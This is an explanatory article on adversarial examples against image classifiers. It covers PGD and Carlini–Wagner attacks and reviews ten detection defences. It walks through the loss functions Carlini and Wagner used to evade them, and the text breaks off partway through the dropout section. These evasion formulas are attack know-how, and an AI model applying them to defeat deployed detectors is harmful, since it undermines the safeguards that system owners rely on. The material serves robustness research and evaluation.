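# Adaptive attacks on input-transformation and detection defences against adversarial examples

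## Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier misclassifies it. The most studied examples are images, such as a photograph of a truck that the classifier labels as a cat after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers first showed in 2013 that neural networks have this weakness, and have since proposed hundreds of defences. Some defences retrain the classifier, while others leave it unchanged and work on its input. An input-transformation defence compresses, blurs, randomises, mixes or denoises the image before classification, and a detector tries to recognise and reject adversarial examples. How well such a defence works depends heavily on whether attackers know about it and how they use that knowledge.

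### Classifiers, distortion and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. For instance, logits of 6 for truck, 4 for car and 1 for cat become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

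Most of the experiments use one of three collections of images. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet is much harder than the other two, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

Distortion is the distance between the original image and the changed one, and researchers usually measure it with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The L2 distortion is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L-infinity distortion is the largest change to any single value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a change of 0.01 to every value has an L-infinity distortion of 0.01 and an L2 distortion of about 0.55. Changing one value by 0.55 gives the same L2 distortion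 but an L-infinity distortion 55 times as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception exactly. Still, a small value of either usually means that the two images look alike.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label. People who propose attacks therefore tend to report targeted results, and people who propose defences tend to report untargeted ones, since it is a stronger claim to succeed at the harder attack or to resist the easier one.

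Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right when an adversary perturbs each one in the worst way the limit allows. Nobody can search every allowed perturbation of an image, so in practice researchers run an attack and measure the classifier's accuracy under it, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack fools the classifier on 400 of 1,000 images, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound to 30% for the same classifier. A lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder to obtain.

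### How many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple account of why small changes can have large effects. It starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results.

Such a classifier might label a CIFAR-10 image "truck" if the sum is positive and "car" if it is negative. In this example, each of its 3,072 weights is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a picture of a truck scores +1.5. The attacker may change each value in the picture by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. This is the customary L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 and equals eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, assuming each has room to change by the full amount. Each change lowers the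 score by only 0.02 × 0.031, or about 0.0006, but all 3,072 together lower it by 1.93. The score falls from +1.5 to −0.43, so the classifier labels the truck a car.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing here. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.035. The attacker moves it much further by matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. The shift is then εmn, where ε is the limit on each change, m the average size of a weight and n the number of values. It therefore grows with the number of pixels, and on a 10 by 10 pixel image with weights of the same size it would be only 0.19. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this attack on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changes of 0.25 per pixel raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large limit, though people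 can still read the digits.

It is less clear whether the same explanation holds for deep networks. Many of them consist of a large number of flat pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, with more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random one, which contradicts the strict form of the linear account. But Carlini and Wagner followed the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found it close to linear (a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10). Both findings can hold because a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. The worked example is best taken as an illustration of how small changes accumulate, not as a full theory of deep networks.

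### Two standard attacks

For a deep network the attacker cannot read the right direction off a list of weights, but he can compute it. The gradient tells him, for each pixel value, how a small increase would change a chosen quantity. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this over and over. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. For an L-infinity limit each step is

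xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign( ∇L(xₖ, y) ) )

Here y is the correct label, α is the step size, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises, and the sign function keeps only "up" or "down" for each pixel value. Proj brings back any value that has gone beyond the limit or outside the valid pixel range. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, which *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses during training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed a one-step version, the fast gradient sign method. One step is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, because the gradient is the same everywhere, but on a deep network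 the gradient changes from point to point, so repeating the step helps.

Mądry and colleagues gave some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. The conjecture is of little use against gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

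PGD fixes the distortion and maximises the loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack does it the other way round and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen misclassification. Carlini and Wagner designed it in 2016 against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded every time. In its L2 form, for an original image x and a target class t, the attack searches for an image x′ that minimises

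‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. In the second, Zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the inner difference is the margin by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's. With the logits given earlier (truck 6, car 4, cat 1) and cat as the target, ℓ is 5. The search lowers ℓ by raising the cat logit and lowering the truck logit, until ℓ reaches its minimum of −κ. With κ = 0, this happens when the cat logit equals the highest other logit, so the resulting example only just crosses the boundary. With κ = 10, the search continues until cat leads by 10, which increases both the distortion and the confidence of the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner found that such high-confidence examples could transfer from an undefended network to a distilled one.

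The constant c weights the misclassification term relative to the distortion term. If c is too small, the search stays near the original image and never changes the label, while too large a value gives distortion so little weight that the search ends up far from the original. Carlini and Wagner choose c by binary search, solving the problem again for each candidate value.

This is also why the loss uses logits rather than probabilities. A confident classifier gives the target class a probability near zero, and small changes to the original image hardly affect it. For a loss built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly half a million. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. Logits vary far less along the way, so a single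 c can work for the whole search. In a comparison on MNIST with randomly chosen targets, the margin loss found adversarial examples for 44% of images when computed on probabilities and for all of them when computed on logits. A researcher who tried only the probability version would have overestimated the network's robustness.

### What the attacker knows

How much the attacker knows about a defence matters as much as the search method. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten detectors, distinguish three attackers:

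- The zero-knowledge attacker builds adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and does not know that a detector is in place. His attack is an oblivious attack.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows which defence is in use and all its parameters, and tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

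The limited-knowledge attacker trains a substitute defence of the same type on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks it with full knowledge, and then tries the resulting adversarial examples on the real system. This is a transfer attack, and it can work because an input that fools one model often fools another. If the detector is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner give this attacker the real classifier and withhold only the detector, so that the test isolates what the detector adds.

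They treat the oblivious attack as the minimum that any defence should withstand. A defence that fails it will fail against better-informed attackers too. Passing it is only weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker has not tried to get past the defence. They run the limited-knowledge test only when the oblivious attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded, since in every other case those two results already determine the outcome.

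An attack is white-box if the attacker has perfect knowledge of the defence, including its architecture and weights. It is adaptive only if it was designed against that particular defence after the defence was fully specified, so a white-box attack need not be adaptive. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and plain PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows every parameter and runs PGD anyway will report a high robust accuracy. He could instead have used the real rounding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it when computing gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against a defence that draws random numbers, he could have averaged the gradient over many draws, which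 is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence includes a detector, a white-box attack whose loss covers only the classifier does not optimise for evading the detector.

The limited-knowledge attacker shows that the distinction runs the other way as well, since his attack is adaptive although he lacks the real parameters.

Even an attack described as adaptive may not suit the defence it is used to test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The papers proposing them all claimed white-box robustness, and almost all reported attacks that they described as adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence using only techniques already in the literature. A common fault in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack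 that had broken an earlier defence without considering what the new defence had changed.

### Why people defend the input

The usual alternative to working on the input is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

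The inner maximum is an attack, approximated by PGD, that finds the perturbation δ that raises the network's loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's parameters θ to keep the loss low even under this perturbation. Every training step has to include an attack, which adds computation. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, put the total at about nine times as many arithmetic operations as normal training. They add that the resulting robustness depends on the kinds of attack used in training.

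Defending the input looks easier by comparison. A compression step or a blur takes very little compute, and an engineer can place it in front of a classifier that somebody else trained. A detector may need its own training, but the classifier can stay the same. Neither approach requires making the network itself less sensitive, which is a harder problem.

The robust accuracy that these defences have to compete with has risen over time. Without any defence, it is close to zero. Stalder and colleagues trained a standard network that classified 74.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.2% under an L-infinity attack with a limit of about 8/255. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% with adversarial training in 2017. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, now reaches 75.28%, and 93.6% on unperturbed images.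 That model, from 2024, is an adversarially trained network with an extra processing step added after training, which *MeanSparse* (2024) describes. The best model without such a step reaches 73.71%. Robustness lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, where the best undefended classifiers reach 99.5%.

These scores are also upper bounds, because they come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack suits ordinary networks with informative gradients but cannot adapt to an unusual defence, so *RobustBench* also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when they classify an image because, according to Huang and colleagues, adaptive attacks often break them and testing them fairly takes more care and computation. Many input-transformation defences are in this group, so their claimed robustness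 has been tested only against the attacks that their developers or later critics thought to try.

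## Ten detection methods tested against an attacker unaware of them

The developers of the first detectors had mostly tested them against weak attacks, such as the one-step fast gradient sign method, and reported high success rates. In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner used their own stronger attack to retest the ten methods proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. They had to reimplement seven of the ten because the developers had not released their code. In the first round of tests, the attacker did not know that a detector was in use.

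Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly rejects. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and a stricter threshold raises both rates. The detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that rejects every input has a detection rate of 100%.

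### Classifiers trained to recognise attacks

The most direct approach is to train a network on both normal and adversarial examples. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) do this by adding a class to the classifier. For MNIST, they train an ordinary ten-class network, attack it to produce adversarial versions of the training images, label these as an eleventh class and train a new network on all the images. The system rejects any input that the new network puts in the eleventh class. They made their fast-gradient training examples with changes of 0.275 per pixel, and the new network detected over 99% of fast-gradient examples with changes of 0.2 or more. It detected only 83.76% of examples from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters a small number of pixels. The extra class also lowered accuracy on ordinary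 digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network on the original images and their adversarial versions to label each image "natural" or "adversarial". Such a detector depends heavily on the examples in its training set. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a detector of this design that failed on perturbations of a different size from those it was trained on, especially smaller ones.

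*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) describes a small detector network that branches off one of the classifier's inner layers and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. Metzen and colleagues train the classifier first, freeze its weights, and then train the detector on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images. Branching from a middle layer worked best for most attacks, probably because the features there are already fairly abstract but still have the full spatial resolution. On CIFAR-10 the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. As with the detector in the review, training on large changes did not generalise to small ones, although training on small changes generalised reasonably well to large ones.

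Metzen and colleagues concluded that the attacks they tested must change inputs in fairly regular ways, because a small network could learn to recognise the changes. If so, the detector has learned the patterns of those particular attacks and may miss an attack that produces different ones.

### Detectors based on principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of images varies most. The first component is the direction with the greatest variance, and each later component is the direction with the greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. There are as many components as pixel values (784 for an MNIST digit), and every image is a weighted sum of them. Ordinary images vary mostly along the first components and hardly at all along the last.

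Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, look for signs of an attack in an image's last principal components. They divide each component's coefficient by its standard deviation over the training images, which puts all components on the same scale. They then compute the variance of the late coefficients, starting from the 700th component on MNIST and the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and treat a high variance as a sign of tampering. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Against the fast gradient sign method, the AUROC was 100% on both datasets. Against an iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10.

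Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2017) discard the late components and train a classifier on roughly the first 20 components of each digit. An attack that relies on the late components should then lose its effect. This is an input-transformation defence by the definitions used here, although Carlini and Wagner count it among the ten detection methods. Its drawback is that the remaining components don't record which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, need that information, so the defence has to use a simpler network.

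Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, apply PCA to the classifier's inner layers. Their first method used the late principal components of one layer and separated adversarial images from normal ones with over 99% accuracy. They abandoned it because those components hardly affect the classification, so an attacker who knew about the test could easily remove the traces of an attack from them. Their final design treats the output of each filter in a convolutional layer as a small image and summarises it by its normalised PCA coefficients, its minimum and maximum values and three percentiles.

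A linear classifier at each layer then classifies these statistics as normal or adversarial. Li and Li arrange the classifiers in a cascade, where an image passes to the next layer only if it looks suspicious, and counts as adversarial only if it looks suspicious at every layer. On ImageNet photographs, the cascade was correct 90.7% of the time with VGG-16 and 83.4% with AlexNet, an older network.

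### Comparing an input with natural images

Grosse and colleagues proposed a second method, which tests a whole batch of images at once. It checks whether the batch could come from the same distribution as a batch of known natural images. The difference is measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two batches in the average value of a function, taken over a family of functions.

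Even two batches of natural images differ a little by chance. To account for this, the tester pools the two batches being compared, splits the pool at random many times, and calculates the share of splits that give a discrepancy at least as large as the original one. This share is the p-value, and a value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the batches differ. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues found that 50 fast-gradient examples or 100 JSMA examples were enough for the test to detect the difference in all 200 repetitions. The test cannot identify which images in a batch are adversarial, so they also developed the extra class.

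Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, test each image separately. They assume that an adversarial example lies away from the natural images of the class that the classifier assigns to it. To measure this they use the network's last hidden layer, where images of one class tend to lie closer together than they do as raw pixels. For an image x that the classifier labels t, the kernel density is

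KDE(x) = (1 / |Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over all s in Xₜ

Here Xₜ is the set of training images with label t, |Xₜ| is their number, and φ(x) is the list of values that x produces in the last hidden layer. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. An image at distance σ contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance 2σ contributes 0.018. The detector rejects an image whose density falls below a threshold. The formula printed in Carlini and Wagner's paper lacks the minus sign. This must be a misprint, because without the sign these contributions would be 2.7 and 55, and distant images would count the most.

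### Dropout and blurring

The second detector from Feinman and colleagues uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network on each pass. Engineers normally disable it once training is over. Feinman and colleagues leave it on and run the same image through the network many times. A natural image should get much the same answer whichever units are missing, while an adversarial example may depend on a delicate combination of them. With L passes, and Fᵣ(x) for the list of class probabilities on pass r, the uncertainty is

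U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σ Fᵣ(x) ‖²

U is the variance of each class probability over the passes, summed over the classes. If every pass gives the same answer, U is zero. Suppose there are two classes, and the passes alternate between giving them probabilities of 90% and 10% and giving them 70% and 30%. The squared lengths are 0.82 and 0.58, which average 0.70. The average answer (80% and 20%) has a squared length of 0.68, so U is 0.02. Carlini and Wagner used 0.02 as the threshold on MNIST, with 30 passes per image, so fairly modest variation between passes is enough to get an image rejected.

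The uncertainty and density scores detect different attacks. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues ran one iterative attack far past the point where the label changes. Only 4.0% of the resulting examples had higher uncertainty than their originals, but 98.8% had lower density. Feinman and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two scores, which gave an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner tested the two scores separately.

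The last of the ten methods is a blur that replaces each pixel with the mean of the 3×3 square around it, so small upward and downward changes to neighbouring pixels largely cancel. If an attacker raises five of the nine values by 0.03 and lowers the other four by 0.03, the mean rises by only 0.003. Li and Li suggested the blur for recovering the correct label after their cascade had flagged an image. On ImageNet, it raised the network's top-five accuracy on flagged adversarial images from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% on the unaltered originals. Li and Li themselves called the experiment overly simplistic.

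### Results against the Carlini–Wagner attack

The table gives the results Carlini and Wagner got when they ran the methods themselves. "Simple attacks" are the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, and a dash means Carlini and Wagner report no figure.

| Method | Simple attacks | Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST | Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | nearly 100% detected | 98.5% detected | 70% detected at a 40% false positive rate |
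| Separate binary classifier | nearly 100% detected | 98% detected | 70% detected at a 40% false positive rate |
| Detector on inner layers | 99% detected | — | 81% detected at a 28% false positive rate |
| Variance of late components | — | detected | no detectable difference |
| Classifier on first components only | — | — | — |
| Cascade on inner layers, first stage | — | 62% detected at a 37% false positive rate | 56% detected at a 40% false positive rate |
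| Maximum mean discrepancy | — | batch of 100 not detected | batch of 10,000 not detected |
| Kernel density | — | detected | fails: 80% of adversarial examples look more natural than the original |
| Dropout uncertainty | 96% detected at a false positive rate below 1% (MNIST) | 75% detected | 95% detected |
| 3×3 mean blur | undoes fast-gradient examples | undoes 80% of low-confidence examples | — |

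Carlini and Wagner conclude that six of the ten methods are much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker doesn't try to evade them. The classifier on the first components is the only method with no result here, because the two tested it only with an adaptive attack.

Carlini and Wagner trained the extra class, the binary classifier and the cascade on examples from their own attack, which gave these detectors an advantage in this test. The 98% and 98.5% results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform against an attack missing from the training set. The failures on CIFAR-10 are more informative, because the first two detectors had the same advantage there and still had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of the adversarial ones. Grosse, Gong and their colleagues had not claimed that their detectors would work on CIFAR-10.

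The figures for the two detectors on inner layers are less certain. Carlini and Wagner found Metzen's detector very hard to train and report their best version, so a more skilful attempt might do better than 81% at a 28% false positive rate. They also describe Li and Li's cascade as rejecting an image if any stage rejects it, whereas Li and Li reject an image only if every stage does. If three independent stages each wrongly rejected 37% of ordinary images, the first rule would reject 75% of them and the second only 5%. However, if each stage caught 62% of adversarial examples, the second rule would catch only 24%. The false positive rates that Carlini and Wagner give for the full cascade, 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, therefore depend on the rule. The single-stage figures in the table do not, and they are already poor.

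Dropout did best overall and was the only method to do better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner do not give the false positive rates for the 75% and 95% figures, which makes them hard to compare with the others. The type of example may also have helped dropout, because their attack stops just across the boundary between two classes, where a few missing units can easily change the answer back. Feinman's result with the attack that went far past the boundary suggests that more confident examples would often look less uncertain, even if the attacker were unaware of the detector. The blur has a similar weakness, since it undid most of the low-confidence examples but high-confidence examples with three times the distortion survived it.

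### Why the late components worked on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner compared how much natural and adversarial MNIST digits use each component, and found no difference in the first components but a large one in the last. They traced this difference, which looks like strong support for Hendrycks and Gimpel, to the way the dataset was made.

Each MNIST image has a smaller picture of a digit in the centre of a 28 by 28 grid, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Because these pixels hardly vary between digits, PCA puts them in the last components. The last 74 of the 784 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An ordinary attack changes border pixels along with the rest, and even a faint grey there causes an enormous deviation in a component that barely varies among natural digits.

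The detector amplifies the effect because it divides each amount by its standard deviation, which is practically zero for these 74 components. All of them fall within the range Hendrycks and Gimpel chose for MNIST, from the 700th component to the last. They were surprised that every fast-gradient digit scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average clean digit. The empty border is a likely explanation, since a real difference in how attacks work is very unlikely to produce a number that large.

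On MNIST, the detector mostly picks up changes to the blank border around the digit. An attacker who knew this could leave the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images in that dataset.

### Smaller changes leave fewer traces

This does not explain the 92.8% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for an iterative attack on CIFAR-10. Part of the gap probably comes from the size of the changes. In a related CIFAR-10 experiment, their iterative attack had an L2 distortion of 0.43, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average of only 0.169 on Carlini and Wagner's undefended network. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

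The batch test also depends on the size of the changes, as Grosse and colleagues' measurements on MNIST show. The discrepancy between natural training and test images was 0.105. Fast-gradient changes of 0.275 per pixel raised it to 0.603, changes of 0.07 raised it to 0.281, and JSMA raised it only to 0.14. An attack on decision trees that altered about one pixel per digit left it at 0.1, and the test missed that attack even with 500 images. So it is not very surprising that the test also missed the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner infer that statistical tests in general will fail without major modification, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one test run with one approximation of the discrepancy.

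Kernel density gave the most surprising result. Feinman and colleagues had also used a Carlini–Wagner attack, in a version that limits the number of changed pixels, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered the density of 92.4% of the images. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version and found that 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than their originals, so no threshold could make low density a reliable sign of an attack. The average L2 distortion in Feinman's experiment was 2.70, about 16 times the 0.169 above, so the two versions produced very different images.

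The density may rise because the two scores refer to different classes; a smaller change alone does not explain the rise. The detector compares a picture of a truck with other trucks, but once an attack has changed the label to "cat", it compares the picture with cats. A truck that was unusual among trucks may well end up in a region where cat images are dense. Feinman and colleagues had seen the density under the wrong class rise step by step during an attack on MNIST. They expected the attack to stop before it reached the region where natural images of that class lie, but on CIFAR-10 it apparently reaches it.

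### False alarms when attacks are rare

Whether a detection rate of 81% at a false positive rate of 28% is useful depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial. For every 1,000 inputs, Metzen's detector, as Carlini and Wagner trained it, would wrongly reject about 280 of the 999 ordinary ones and catch 0.81 attacks on average, so only about one alarm in 346 would be real.

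Metzen and colleagues measured accuracy on a test set that hides this problem because half of its images were adversarial. At that share of attacks, the same detector with the same two rates has an accuracy of 76.5%, and about three in four of its alarms are real.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that an alarm could prompt a person to step in, for instance when a face-recognition system checks an identity. At these rates, that person would have to examine more than a quarter of all inputs, nearly all of them harmless, and the detector would still miss about one attack in five. Carlini and Wagner recommend that developers report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Even if this detector could still catch 81% of attacks at that rate, about twelve in thirteen alarms would be false.

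## How Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attacks evaded the ten detectors

An attacker who knows about a detector has to find an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner wrote both conditions into the function that their attack minimises. They otherwise kept the attack the same, using gradient descent to search for the smallest change to the image that works. Different kinds of detector needed different functions, and most of the difficulty was in finding one whose gradients could guide the search.

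Carlini and Wagner also set a demanding standard for success. They assumed that the detector's owner would tolerate a false positive rate as high as 50%, and aimed for adversarial examples that the detector would still catch only half the time, which is no better than guessing. A real owner would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%, which would make the detector easier to evade. A practical attack would therefore probably need less distortion than they report.

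### Joining the classifier and the detector

The network that Grosse and colleagues trained has an eleventh class for adversarial images, so the attacker can run the Carlini–Wagner attack on it directly. If the network labels an image as one of the ten digits, it has not flagged that image as adversarial. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST, and the mean L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

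Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network. Carlini and Wagner joined it to the classifier in a function G, which acts as a classifier with one extra class:

Gᵢ(x) = Zᵢ(x), for each ordinary class i

Gₐ(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max{Zᵢ(x)}, for the extra "adversarial" class

Here Zᵢ is the classifier's logit for class i, and D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive if the detector rejects the image and negative if it accepts it. Suppose the classifier gives truck a logit of 4 and cat a logit of 1. With a detector score of +0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is the highest value, so G labels the image adversarial. With a score of −0.5, the extra class gets only 0.5 × 4 = 2, so G labels the image a truck. Any image that gets an ordinary label from G therefore gets the same label from the classifier and passes the detector.

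The attack can now treat the values of G as the logits of a single network. If the target is cat and the detector score is +0.5, the extra class has the highest value, 6, and cat has 1, so the attack must close a gap of 5. It can narrow the gap by lowering the detector score or raising the cat logit. If it reaches an image with logits of 5 for cat and 3 for truck and a detector score of −0.2, the extra class has a value of 4. Cat then has the highest value, and the image meets both conditions.

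G works only if the top logit is positive, a condition that Carlini and Wagner do not mention. If the top logit is −2 and the detector score is +0.5, the extra class has a logit of −3, so G does not choose it even though the detector rejects the image. The attacker can avoid this by adding the same large enough constant to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The attack is sensitive to the constant c. On an undefended network, Carlini and Wagner had found that it rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and that it always succeeded but became less efficient when c was above 1. They therefore made G mostly linear, so that a single value of c could work for the whole search. For a given top logit, the value of the extra class rises linearly with the detector score.

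Against Gong's detector the attack again succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31. Carlini and Wagner were not surprised that the two figures were so close, because the defences are very similar. They used the same G against Metzen's detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, and the mean distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227. A distortion of 0.227 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would change each value by about 0.004, or roughly one of the 255 brightness steps.

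### Changing only the first principal components

Bhagoji and colleagues' classifier uses only the first principal components, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses only the last ones. Carlini and Wagner defeated both with attacks that changed only the first components.

Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of Bhagoji's classifier, keeping between 9 and 784 components, and attacked each one. The version with 25 components was the hardest to attack and needed nearly three times as much distortion as the version with all 784. However, the defence requires a fully connected network, and such networks were already easy to attack. Almost any undefended convolutional network needed more distortion than the 25-component version, and the one they used for comparison was also more accurate (99.5% on ordinary digits, against about 97%).

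Removing principal components might still have helped with a different type of network, so Carlini and Wagner tested a design that Bhagoji and colleagues had described but not adopted. It reduces the image to its first principal components, converts these back into an image and gives that to a convolutional network. This classifier was no more robust than an undefended convolutional network.

An attacker targeting this design has no reason to alter the late components, because doing so would add distortion without affecting the label. The adversarial example therefore has nearly the same late components as the original image. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector measures only these components, so it gives both images nearly the same score and has to accept the adversarial example if it accepts the original.

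### A penalty for low density

Feinman's kernel density detector rejects an image that lies too far from the training images of its assigned class. On CIFAR-10 it had already failed against the oblivious attack, so Carlini and Wagner built an adaptive attack only for MNIST. They added a second loss term to the original attack:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) )

where

ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − ε, 0 )

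The value ε is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty ℓ₂ is zero when the adversarial example's density is at least that of the median training image. If the median density is 0.02, ε is about 3.9. An image with a density of 0.0001 then has a penalty of 5.3, one with a density of 0.01 has a penalty of 0.7, and one with a density of 0.03 has none.

The logarithm makes the penalty easier to minimise. An image three bandwidths away from every training image in the class has a density of about 10⁻⁴, and one five bandwidths away has a density of about 10⁻¹¹. A loss based on the density itself would be almost flat at both distances. The negative logarithms of these densities are about 9 and 25, a large enough difference to guide the search towards higher density.

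The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually rejects, and then starts from that image and minimises the function with the penalty. The two stages can use different values of c. To save computation, Carlini and Wagner began by estimating the density from 100 randomly chosen training images, rather than recomputing it over the whole set at every step. The resulting examples evaded the detector with a mean distortion of 3.81, at which people begin to notice something wrong with the digits.

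Adding two losses together has a weakness that Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call perturbation waste. The search may use its distortion to push the detector score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. The right weight for each loss isn't known in advance and may change during the search. The penalty for low density is less prone to this waste than a plain weighted sum because it stops at zero, but the relative weight of the two terms is still fixed.

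Bryniarski and colleagues remove the weight. Their simpler attack follows the classifier's gradient until the image has the target label, then follows the detector's gradient, returning to the classifier's whenever the label is lost. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, each step undoes the one before. Their second attack avoids this by removing the part of each step that lies along the other gradient. For example, if the step for the classifier is (3, 4) and the detector's gradient points along the first axis, the attacker takes the step (0, 4), which for small steps barely changes the detector score. A badly weighted sum can make a detector look stronger than it is, so a failed weighted-sum attack is weak evidence of robustness.

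### Why the combined function failed against dropout

Feinman's dropout detector rejects an image if the network's outputs vary too much when random units are switched off. Carlini and Wagner first reused G, replacing the detector score with U(x) − τ, where U is the uncertainty and τ its threshold. This time the attack rarely produced a successful adversarial example.

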